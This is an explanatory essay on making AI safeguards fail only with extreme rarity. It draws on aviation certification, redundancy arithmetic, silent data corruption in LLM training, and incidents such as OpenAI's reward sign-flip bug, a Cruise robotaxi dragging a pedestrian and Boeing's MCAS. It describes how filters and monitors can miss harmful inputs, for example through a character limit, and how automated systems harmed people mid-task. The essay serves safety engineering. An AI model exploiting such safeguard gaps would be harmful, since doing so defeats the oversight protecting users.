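# Engineering AI safeguards so that their failure is extremely improbable

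## What "extremely improbable" means and the two ways a safeguard fails

An AI safeguard is anything engineers place in or around an AI system to keep it from doing harm, such as a filter that screens a chatbot's answers or a limiter that overrides a self-driving car's steering. Some engineers want safeguards so reliable that nobody expects ever to see one fail. They borrow from industries that have pursued this goal for decades, especially civil aviation. Their methods include duplicate components, mathematical proofs about software, simple guards that monitor complicated machinery, and statistics for events too rare to observe directly.

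Each method supports a claim about a safety property, which is a statement, precise enough to check, of what a system must always or never do. For example, "The assistant never reveals a user's password" is a safety property once someone has defined "reveals".

Calling a safeguard's failure "extremely improbable" can mean either that we have never seen it fail or that we have reason to think it almost never will. Suppose a filter has screened ten million messages and missed nothing. That record is evidence only about similar messages, and it is far too short to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion. The second claim needs a different kind of support.

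The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes that support. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The essay's author, an AI safety researcher, spent years as a physicist at an engineering firm. Engineers there knew exactly what a device should do and in which conditions. They had a model of how it worked, from the tolerances of single components to the performance of the whole, and the model predicted that the device would work. Their tests produced measurements as well as a pass or fail, so a mismatch with the model could reveal something the model had left out. Some of the author's colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. It worked the first time, although they could not test it in those conditions beforehand.

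Nobody has a model of that kind for a large neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long experience of assessing critical software, conclude in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that evaluators must treat such networks as black boxes, testing and attacking them from outside, which yields very low confidence. They also distinguish how safe a system is from how sure the assessor can be of that assessment, which people often confuse. An assessor who is 95% confident that a system meets a given failure rate should expect to be wrong one time in twenty, however low that rate is.

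### The aviation rule

The phrase "extremely improbable" comes from the certification of airliners. A binding regulation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires manufacturers to show that failures with worse outcomes will be rarer. The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309 gives non-binding guidance on how to show this. The first version dates from 1982, and the current one is *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

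| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Usual number, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Major | Much less safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Hazardous | Crew near its limits, a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ |
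| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The FAA calls a failure extremely improbable if it does not expect the failure to occur even once in the working lives of all the aircraft of one type. The numerical threshold is one in a billion per flight hour. The two definitions roughly agree. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours, so at one failure per billion hours, the expected number of failures is 0.09.

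The one-in-a-billion limit came from rough estimates. In the 1960s, as the FAA recounts, the British authority certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore capped all system-related catastrophes together at one per ten million flight hours. Analysing every hazard against a shared cap proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours. The limit applies to each failure condition separately. With a hundred conditions all at their limit, the imaginary fleet above would suffer nine catastrophes.

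The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion limit because aircraft designed under it and the rest of the guidance have had an acceptable record. But it won't accept a calculation below that limit if experience shows that the failure can happen. Because failure data for components are rough, a result three times over the limit can still pass. Other industries choose different figures. An engineer who works on driver assistance for cars, interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), aims for 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, ten times looser than the aviation limit.

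Besides meeting the numerical limit on probability, a design must ensure that no single failure leads to a catastrophe. The designer has to assume that any one component or connection fails during a flight, however reliable it is calculated to be, and show that the aircraft survives. When the FAA revised its rules in 2024, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator objected to a related requirement on structural loads. They wanted to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable, while Boeing favored the stricter approach. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA kept those failures in because it judged that excluding them would reduce safety. The circular allows narrow exceptions, including failures so implausible that any experienced engineer would dismiss them, but a manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to argue that a failure qualifies.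 The single-failure requirement guards against errors in such calculations, because the aircraft still has something else to rely on if an analyst has misjudged a part's failure rate a thousandfold.

### Random failure, systematic failure and unanticipated behaviour

The FAA reserves its probabilities for hazards it calls "statistically controllable". Many failures are not of that kind.

A random failure has a physical cause and happens by chance. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of university teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, uses the definition from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, in which hardware degrades in some way and fails at a random time. The *Random Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, adds that individual failures can't be predicted but their rate may be. This matters most for engineering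 because a predictable rate lets engineers calculate how likely a failure is. In an AI system, for example, a stray particle might flip one bit in the memory of a machine running a filter that screens messages to a chatbot, causing the filter to pass a request it should have blocked. The same filter would block that message if it ran on another machine.

A systematic failure comes from an error of specification, design or code. It recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur, and the only way to remove it is to change the design or the process that produced the design. Lundteigen and Rausand's examples include a gas detector whose installers left the cover on and a valve fitted backwards. If a programmer wrote the filter to read only the first 4,000 characters of each message, every copy of the filter would miss any harmful request after that point, every time.

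An analyst can still attach a probability to this failure. If one message in 50,000 is long and hides something harmful near the end, the filter misses one message in 50,000. Lundteigen and Rausand accept that a systematic failure may look random when its trigger arrives at random. But the probability depends more on who is sending the messages than on the filter, and it approaches one for any sender who has discovered this weakness.

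Aviation handles such errors without calculating their probability. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems because engineers cannot determine all the states a system might enter. It instead accepts "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and implementation that is more rigorous where the consequences are worse. Completing the process gives grounds for confidence but does not yield a failure rate.

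Unanticipated behaviour is behaviour in conditions the designers never considered, so nobody assigned it a probability. Suppose they built the filter for messages that people type. A year later, the operator connects the chatbot to other AI programs, which send it spreadsheets and computer code, and nobody has considered how the filter will handle them. The filter may have no bugs and do everything required by its specification, the exact statement of what it should do, but the specification does not cover these inputs.

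Systematic failure and unanticipated behaviour overlap, since a missing case is also a specification error and repeats just as reliably. However, an inspector can find a systematic failure such as the 4,000-character bug by comparing the code with the full specification, while that comparison won't reveal unanticipated behaviour such as the spreadsheet case, which the specification doesn't cover.

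Experience in aviation suggests that mistaken requirements deserve the most worry. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to build software to its specification. Investigators have traced the failures to requirements, where engineers misjudged the hazards or the environment or wrote the wrong rules for dealing with them. The claim is sweeping, and the record partly reflects the time and money manufacturers spend checking their code, which they know how to do. But it does mean that the remaining danger is in the requirements, which the probability calculations do not cover.

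A trained neural network can also fail when its hardware works and its code has no identifiable mistake, for example by misreading a photograph. The International Organization for Standardization's specification for AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024) therefore lists "output insufficiencies" alongside random hardware errors and systematic errors.

Writers on uncertainty draw similar distinctions. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts the doubts that can undermine an argument for a system's safety. Some concern inherent randomness, which engineers address with wider margins. Others concern gaps in knowledge, which more data can fill. The rest, which the paper calls "ontological", concern risks that nobody has identified. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) argues that developers of automated vehicles can never dismiss ontological doubts, because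 the vehicles operate in an open world, though it concedes that the line between missing data and a wrong model is blurred. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) focuses on whether the analyst's variables and categories are adequate, a doubt that collecting more data under the same categories would not settle.

### The design basis

Engineers can't prepare a system for everything, so safety-critical industries specify a design basis, which is the set of conditions the system must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the nuclear industry sets these limits using justified worst cases, such as the heaviest object that might crash into the reactor building or the largest credible tsunami. If the plant survives those, it should survive anything milder.

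Aviation works similarly. Manufacturers must show that equipment functions throughout the aircraft's approved operating conditions, but they consider weather only up to the severity set by certification standards and precedent. The FAA's table of accepted probabilities has values for some icing conditions but not the most severe. For ordinary icing, an analyst must assume that the aircraft will encounter it, a probability of 1. For icing from unusually large supercooled drops, the analyst may use one in a hundred per flight hour. For icing worse than the aircraft's certification covers, the table lists "No accepted standard data", and analysts must justify any value below 1.

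Some threats fall outside the design basis because engineers considered them and judged them not credible, and others because nobody thought of them. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that redundancy and fault tolerance often cope well with events inside the design basis. For events outside it, they suggest more varied and better-resourced systems, but warn that such systems may cost more and perform worse against the expected threats.

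Even if a system rarely operates outside its design basis, failures there can dominate its overall failure rate. Imagine a system that fails once in a billion hours inside its design basis, spends one hour in 10,000 outside it, and fails in half of those outside hours. Overall, it fails about once in 20,000 hours. Making it a thousand times more reliable inside the design basis would barely change that rate.

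How much this matters for AI is in dispute. In the comments on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, one reader proposed aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a language model withstanding certain kinds of attack in 99.99% of single responses. The essay's author compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track. A car that is 99.99% reliable there may be 10% reliable, or not reliable at all, at speed in cold rain. The proposal is reasonable where a developer can keep the conditions fixed, as with a filter that accepts only short typed text. It is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because their developers do not know where customers will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that anyone can easily list a set of worst cases with adequate coverage.

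### What redundancy buys

Inside the design basis, the standard remedy for unreliable parts is redundancy, which means having more than one component able to do a job, so that one can fail without the system failing. Defence in depth means placing several successive protections in the path of a hazard, each meant to hold if the others fail.

Layering is appealing because several mediocre layers can make a very reliable safeguard if their failures are independent. If each of *n* such layers fails with probability *p*, all of them fail together with probability *pⁿ*. For example, if each filter misses one harmful message in a hundred (*p* = 0.01), two filters both miss one in 10,000, three miss one in a million, and five miss one in ten billion.

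Layers of this kind suit a task where any one of them can stop the harm. A flight computer has to keep producing commands, so designers can instead run three computers and follow the majority. A two-out-of-three vote fails when exactly two computers fail, with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or when all three do, with probability *p*³, for a total of 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This pessimistically assumes that any two wrong answers form a wrong majority. With *p* = 0.01, the total is 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, or about one in 3,400. The vote is therefore about 34 times less likely to fail than one computer, and about 300 times more likely to fail than a safeguard that fails only when all three of its layers do.

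In return, a majority vote blocks fewer harmless messages. Suppose each filter mistakenly blocks one harmless message in a hundred. Three successive filters, any of which can block a message, stop nearly 3% of harmless messages, while a majority vote stops only about 0.03%. But if each component is wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong more often than any single component.

Both formulas assume that failures are independent. If one message in 1,000 defeats every filter for a shared reason, adding filters cannot bring the overall failure rate below one in 1,000. Engineers call the simultaneous failure of redundant components for one shared reason a common-cause failure. The FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. Analysts therefore look for shared causes one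 by one, such as equipment installed side by side, a burst tyre or a mistake in a common specification. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that building the components differently, which engineers call diversity, increases reliability overall, but they consider the gain very difficult to quantify.

The value of *p* also needs a source. For hardware, it can come from failure records. The FAA does not consider numerical estimates feasible for errors by pilots and mechanics, which is a reason to doubt a figure such as 0.01 for the failure probability of a human reviewer in a chain of AI safeguards.

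For a backup that can fail silently, *p* also depends on how often somebody checks it. In an FAA example, a component fails unnoticed four times per million hours and technicians inspect it every 1,000 hours. Multiplying the two gives a 0.004 chance that it has already failed when needed. The other failure required for a catastrophe has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a flight of two and a half hours, so the chance of both is one in a billion. The design still violates the 2024 rule, which caps the chance of such a hidden failure at one in 1,000. Inspecting the component every 250 hours would reduce the chance to that cap. An AI filter that has crashed and now lets every message through poses the same problem, and the remedy is to test it often with messages it ought to block.

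### Small rates at large scale

A failure probability means little without its unit. The aviation limit is per hour of flight, but people often quote AI failures per answer or per decision, and a busy system makes many decisions in an hour.

A safeguard that makes 1,000 decisions a second makes about 31.5 billion a year. If it fails on one decision in a billion, it fails about 31 times a year, or roughly once every twelve days. That is 0.0036 failures per hour, a little above aviation's usual limit for minor failures. The aviation standard for catastrophic failures is also one in a billion, but per hour rather than per decision. To meet it, the safeguard could fail on no more than about three decisions in ten million billion.

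Whether 31 failures a year are tolerable depends on the harm each one causes. A missed rude remark is an annoyance, but a missed instruction to open a valve in a chemical plant may kill people. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that even minor risks may become intolerable when a widely used system repeats them on a vast scale.

The figure of 31 also assumes that failures occur independently, scattered through the year. Random hardware failures may nearly fit that assumption, but a systematic fault such as the 4,000-character limit does not. The filter might miss nothing for eleven months, until a popular new application begins attaching long documents to every message. At 1,000 decisions a second, if one in a hundred of those messages hides something harmful past the limit, the filter misses 36,000 harmful messages in the first hour.

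## Rare glitches: corrupted computation in AI training and serving

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. The program keeps running and uses the wrong result in later calculations. This is the clearest example of a random failure in AI systems, and operators of large clusters can estimate its rate by counting incidents.

### How a chip goes wrong

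Radiation can flip a bit in a healthy chip, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes such events as comparatively rare at ground level. Defective chips are the bigger problem for AI developers. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, studied 23 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) that had produced corrupted data. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults. Another quarter appeared within two months, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until they make arithmetic errors.

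A defective GPU may still give correct results nearly all the time. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the calculations that had exposed the faults, some GPUs failed every time and others about once in a hundred million replays. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), also working with ByteDance's clusters, report in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that one GPU made mistakes only when the numbers it multiplied fell within certain ranges. For a calculation whose correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, it sometimes returned nearly zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

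### How one wrong number spreads

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, in many small steps. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips compute the model's predictions and the loss, which measures how wrong those predictions are. In the backward pass, the chips compute a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. Large training runs divide the data among many chips, combine their gradients and apply the same update to every copy of the model. One corrupted gradient can therefore corrupt every copy, and all later steps start from the corrupted parameters.

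The harm depends partly on which bit flips. Many developers train with bfloat16, a format that uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its exponent (the power of two that sets its size) and seven for its remaining digits. Flipping one of the last seven changes the number by less than a factor of two. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, which turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in each position while training a small language model, and only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Errors in the backward pass caused most of the damage.

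The damage also depends on where the fault occurs. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of two small models. Most faults in the forward pass made the loss jump, but later training steps largely repaired the damage. However, faults in the "queries" and "keys", the numbers that determine how much weight each word gives to other words, barely changed the loss at first and did the most lasting damage. An engineer who watches only the loss would therefore tend to notice the less harmful faults. Both research groups injected errors far more often than real hardware produces them, so their results show which faults are dangerous but not how much damage to expect in practice.

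*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used real faulty machines instead. The researchers borrowed 15 that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy machine. The losses were almost identical, although the parameters drifted steadily apart. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the fine-tuned models were about as accurate as those from the healthy machine, but one faulty machine produced two models that scored zero on tests where the healthy machine's models scored 91% and 87%. In at least one of those cases, the loss had jumped near the end of training, which left no time to recover.

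Corruption can also occur while a finished model is answering users. A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each depends on those before it, so an error that changes one token can alter the rest of the answer. A fault in a temporary calculation affects only that answer, but a fault that changes a stored parameter can affect every later answer from that copy of the model until the operator reloads it.

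### Measured rates

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 model, lists 419 unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' main memory and 54 to software bugs. Silent data corruption caused six, an average of one every nine days. In *Gemini* (2023), the report on its first Gemini models, Google similarly expected corruption to affect training every week or two.

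Meta has since published figures for a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) attribute 37 of 678 unexpected interruptions to silent corruption or other numerical errors. They traced all 37 to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

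Lei and colleagues provide the best basis for estimating a rate because they checked calculations continuously during training. They found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per GPU-hour. In aviation, that rate would be acceptable for a "major" failure but not for a "hazardous" one. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, and a cluster of 100,000 about every 19 hours.

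A few machines cause most of the errors behind these averages. The 18 incidents came from 13 GPUs, so finding and removing a bad GPU prevents further errors. The counts are minimums because they exclude undetected corruption.

### Error-correcting memory and checksums

The first defence is error-correcting memory. It uses extra storage for bits that record whether overlapping groups of data bits contain an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of mismatches identifies it, and the hardware flips it back. Altenbernd and colleagues explain that the common version corrects one wrong bit and detects two, but can miss three or more.

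Error-correcting memory cannot protect a calculation. If the arithmetic circuits produce a wrong number, the memory stores it as is. Zheng and colleagues report that error correction protected the memory in their machines and that memory was not the source of the corruption they found.

Checksums can protect the most common calculation in a language model, the multiplication of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Suppose a chip multiplies these two:

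$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the answer add up to 41 and 93. The chip can also find those totals without using the answer. It adds up each row of *B*, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies *A* by the column of those sums. The results are 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

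Now suppose a flipped bit turns the 50 into 54. The second row then adds up to 97 instead of 93, and the second column to 76 instead of 72. The wrong entry is where that row and column meet, and subtracting 4 corrects it. In principle, these checks add little computation. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the row check adds about one multiplication for every 4,096 in the original calculation.

Rounding makes this much harder. Bfloat16 has so few digits that it must store 1,001 as 1,000, so the two totals often disagree even on a healthy chip. The checker has to tolerate some disagreement, so it can miss real errors that fall within the tolerance. Ma and colleagues note that the standard formula for the tolerance assumes that the number of terms in each sum times the relative rounding error is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, the product is 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 32 in bfloat16.

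When the researchers tried checksums in 32-bit arithmetic on their faulty machines, only one machine triggered frequent alarms. In bfloat16, the checks raised false alarms on healthy machines. The researchers suggest that many errors were too small to exceed the tolerance or happened outside matrix multiplication. Zheng and colleagues' findings support the second explanation, because the circuits for complex mathematical functions in their GPUs failed more often than those for multiplying matrices.

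Lei and colleagues made checksums more useful by treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. Their system computes the checksum totals with the extra precision available inside modern GPUs. When the totals disagree suspiciously, it repeats the calculation when a GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the results bit by bit. It also compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice. The system slowed training by 0.86%. After its introduction, other methods found only one further incident.

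### Recomputation

Repeating a calculation and comparing the results can catch errors of any size in any operation. Repeating everything would roughly double the computation, so Xia and colleagues repeat only the query and key calculations, where faults cause lasting damage unnoticed. Elsewhere they use checks that require less computation. Their complete system slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

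Their method repeats the calculation on the same GPU, which works if the fault is temporary and will not recur in the same way. The ByteDance evidence casts doubt on that assumption, because all the incidents that Lei and colleagues found came from lasting defects. A GPU that makes the same error both times will pass the comparison. Repeating the calculation on a second chip avoids this problem, but a mismatch shows only that one of the two is wrong. Identifying which one requires a third chip and a majority vote, or a separate investigation.

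Comparing chips to find faulty ones only works if healthy chips give identical answers. They often don't, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Developers therefore fix the order of operations and the seeds for any random choices. Zheng and colleagues found that this did not measurably slow training.

Their system starts when something suspicious happens, such as a jump in the loss. It divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares short fingerprints of the results. These comparisons slow the replay by 3%. Once the results differ, engineers can remove the affected machines, resume training within an hour and look for the defective GPU separately. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar system, which immediately repeats any suspicious training step and compares results from each chip. In earlier runs, finding a faulty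 machine could take many hours. But replay triggered by a warning sign won't catch the gradual drift that Ma and colleagues saw, because the loss looked normal.

Operators also test chips before and between training runs. Zheng and colleagues say that standard synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues say that diagnostic suites miss about 30%. The papers may describe different tests, but by either figure many defective GPUs pass.

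### Checkpoints and rollback

Training systems regularly save the state of the model as a checkpoint. When an operator finds corruption, they remove the faulty machine, reload an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training steps since then. This works only if the checkpoint predates the corruption, and when detection is slow, several checkpoints may already be corrupted.

In experiments on a single GPU with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Altenbernd and colleagues limited the damage from faults by catching them early. They watched for parameter updates that showed signs of harmful corruption and, when they saw one, repeated only the latest training step.

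Restarting a large cluster after every failure wastes much of its training time. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, though most of these failures would not be silent. If each restart stops the whole cluster for ten minutes, the cluster trains for only eight minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time. They propose dividing the cluster into groups that each hold a copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and it then catches up with the others. This reduces the stoppage to three minutes and raises the useful share of time to 80%.

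### Effects on safety training

Developers train chatbots to refuse some harmful requests, and what the model learns from that training is stored in the same parameters as everything else it has learned, so corruption could weaken its refusals. Altenbernd and colleagues cite experiments in which random bit flips substantially degraded language models' answers, and larger models were no more resistant. But a model's answers can get worse without it losing its refusals, and a model that produces nonsense may be less dangerous than a fluent one that no longer refuses.

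The fine-tuning experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest how a subtler change could go unnoticed. On one set of reading questions, most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines were as accurate as the healthy machine's model but answered about 5% of the questions differently. This difference was no larger than the 6.7% caused by shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine. The questions were multiple-choice and did not measure refusals. A developer who has recovered from corruption would need to repeat the safety tests as well as check the loss.

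### Software faults that look like glitches

Engineers often repeat a run to distinguish hardware faults from software bugs. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs started from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in only some of the runs, and at different steps. A bug would usually appear at the same step each time, so the engineers correctly suspected the hardware.

The same reasoning can mislead. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three software faults that intermittently made its Claude chatbot's answers worse that August and September. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, until a routine change to how the system distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault, a configuration error, occasionally inserted Thai or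 Chinese characters into English answers and obvious mistakes into code.

The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. To choose each token, Claude's software ranks the candidates by probability and picks at random from the most likely ones. It used a fast, approximate method to find them, and the compiler bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. The errors depended on how many requests the chip was processing together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

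To users this looked like random degradation, and Anthropic's evaluations did not reveal it. But every chip was executing its instructions correctly. If Anthropic had processed each request on two identical chips, with the same compiled program and the same batch of requests, both would have produced the same error and the comparison would have passed. A second server of the wrong type would not have helped either. The token-selection code did give correct results on ordinary processors, so a comparison with a different kind of chip could have exposed the compiler bug.

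Comparing copies of a model catches some software bugs, but not errors that every copy shares. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the Laguna language models, reports that fingerprint checks meant to detect faulty GPUs also exposed programming errors that made copies of the model diverge.

OpenAI made an error of that kind in 2019 and described it that year in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*. Its researchers were training a language model to write text that people rated highly, for example for being positive and happy. The training score was, in essence, *r* − *βK*, where *r* is the predicted human rating, *K* measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, a model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well.

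Someone reorganising the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI says that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals probably cancelled out for the penalty. Reversing the whole score gives −*r* + *βK*, which rewards gibberish. Reversing the penalty's own sign as well gives −*r* − *βK*, which favours fluent text that people dislike. The human raters were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else.

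More hardware would not have helped, because every chip would have computed the same reversed score. Checksums would have passed, and restarting from a checkpoint would have rerun the same faulty code. The people rating the text could see something was wrong, but the researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord Toyota factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

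## Unanticipated behaviour: the Cruise robotaxi and the Boeing 737 MAX

The reversed reward at OpenAI was a coding error, and carefully comparing the code with its purpose would have exposed it. Some failures cannot be found that way. In two well-documented transport cases, an automatic protection acted much as its designers intended, but in a situation they had misjudged. A Cruise robotaxi tried to pull out of traffic after a collision, with a pedestrian underneath it. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX lowered the noses of two airliners in response to false sensor readings, and both crashed.

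### How the robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

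Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and published a redacted version of the analysis (Cruise, 2024). Stanford CIS (2024), a technology-law centre, cautions that the redactions are heavy and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, assembled a timeline from the same material in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and judged the car more harshly.

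| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the robotaxi's lane while it accelerates from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She lands 21.5 feet ahead of the robotaxi, which is moving at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
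| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Until the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software tracked both accurately, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path, not for collisions between other road users, so the robotaxi carried on at about 18 mph.

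Cruise called the robotaxi's collision with the pedestrian unavoidable. Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped in time only if it had commanded the brakes the instant she landed in its lane, and thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points out that the car had earlier accelerated the whole time she was in front of it, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

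The dragging is easier to judge, because Exponent accepts that an attentive human would not have driven on. After the impact, the collision detection subsystem, part of the car's software, had to determine which side of the car was involved. It relied on where the tracking software had last placed nearby objects. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar (laser) sensors could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

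After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but Cruise had programmed it to respond to a side impact by moving to the outermost lane and stopping out of traffic. It was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on to find another. The failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference at this point, because the subsystem treated everything except vehicles as a vulnerable person.

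Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term is misleading, since it means only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, and another action may be safer. The robotaxi sent remote staff a request for help, but it stood still for only a twentieth of a second, and the car was already pulling over when they connected. One of its cameras showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify what they were.

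A check meant to detect malfunctions, not a trapped pedestrian, stopped the car. Her body obstructed the wheels until their speeds no longer matched, and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car might have continued dragging her for up to 100 feet.

### What the recall changed

A month later, Cruise recalled the collision detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a car with the updated software would have remained stationary after its first stop. The update changed how the car responded after a collision, but did not address its acceleration towards a pedestrian or its failure to foresee a collision in the next lane.

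Cruise also searched its driving records and ran simulations, and estimated that the old software would cause a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 15 mph, that is between 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. Aviation's limit for a failure that seriously injures a few people is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so even the low end of Cruise's range would exceed it.

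The collision also fits the pessimistic end better than the optimistic one, though a single event can't establish the rate. Cruise's cars had driven roughly five million miles by then. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 5% if the rate is one per 100 million miles, and about 39% if it is one per 10 million.

### MCAS and its single sensor

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was conventional software, not AI. Engineers wrote its rules rather than training it on data.

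The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air) was already high. If that angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift. MCAS countered the engines' effect by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's safety analysis. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), explains that MCAS lowered the nose when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side,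 but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The aircraft automatically commanded the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The pilots countered all but the last few commands, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right. The flight data suggest that the crew disconnected the stabiliser's motor, as the emergency procedure required, and later reconnected it while struggling to raise the nose. MCAS then commanded the nose down again, and 157 people died.

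### The assumed pilot

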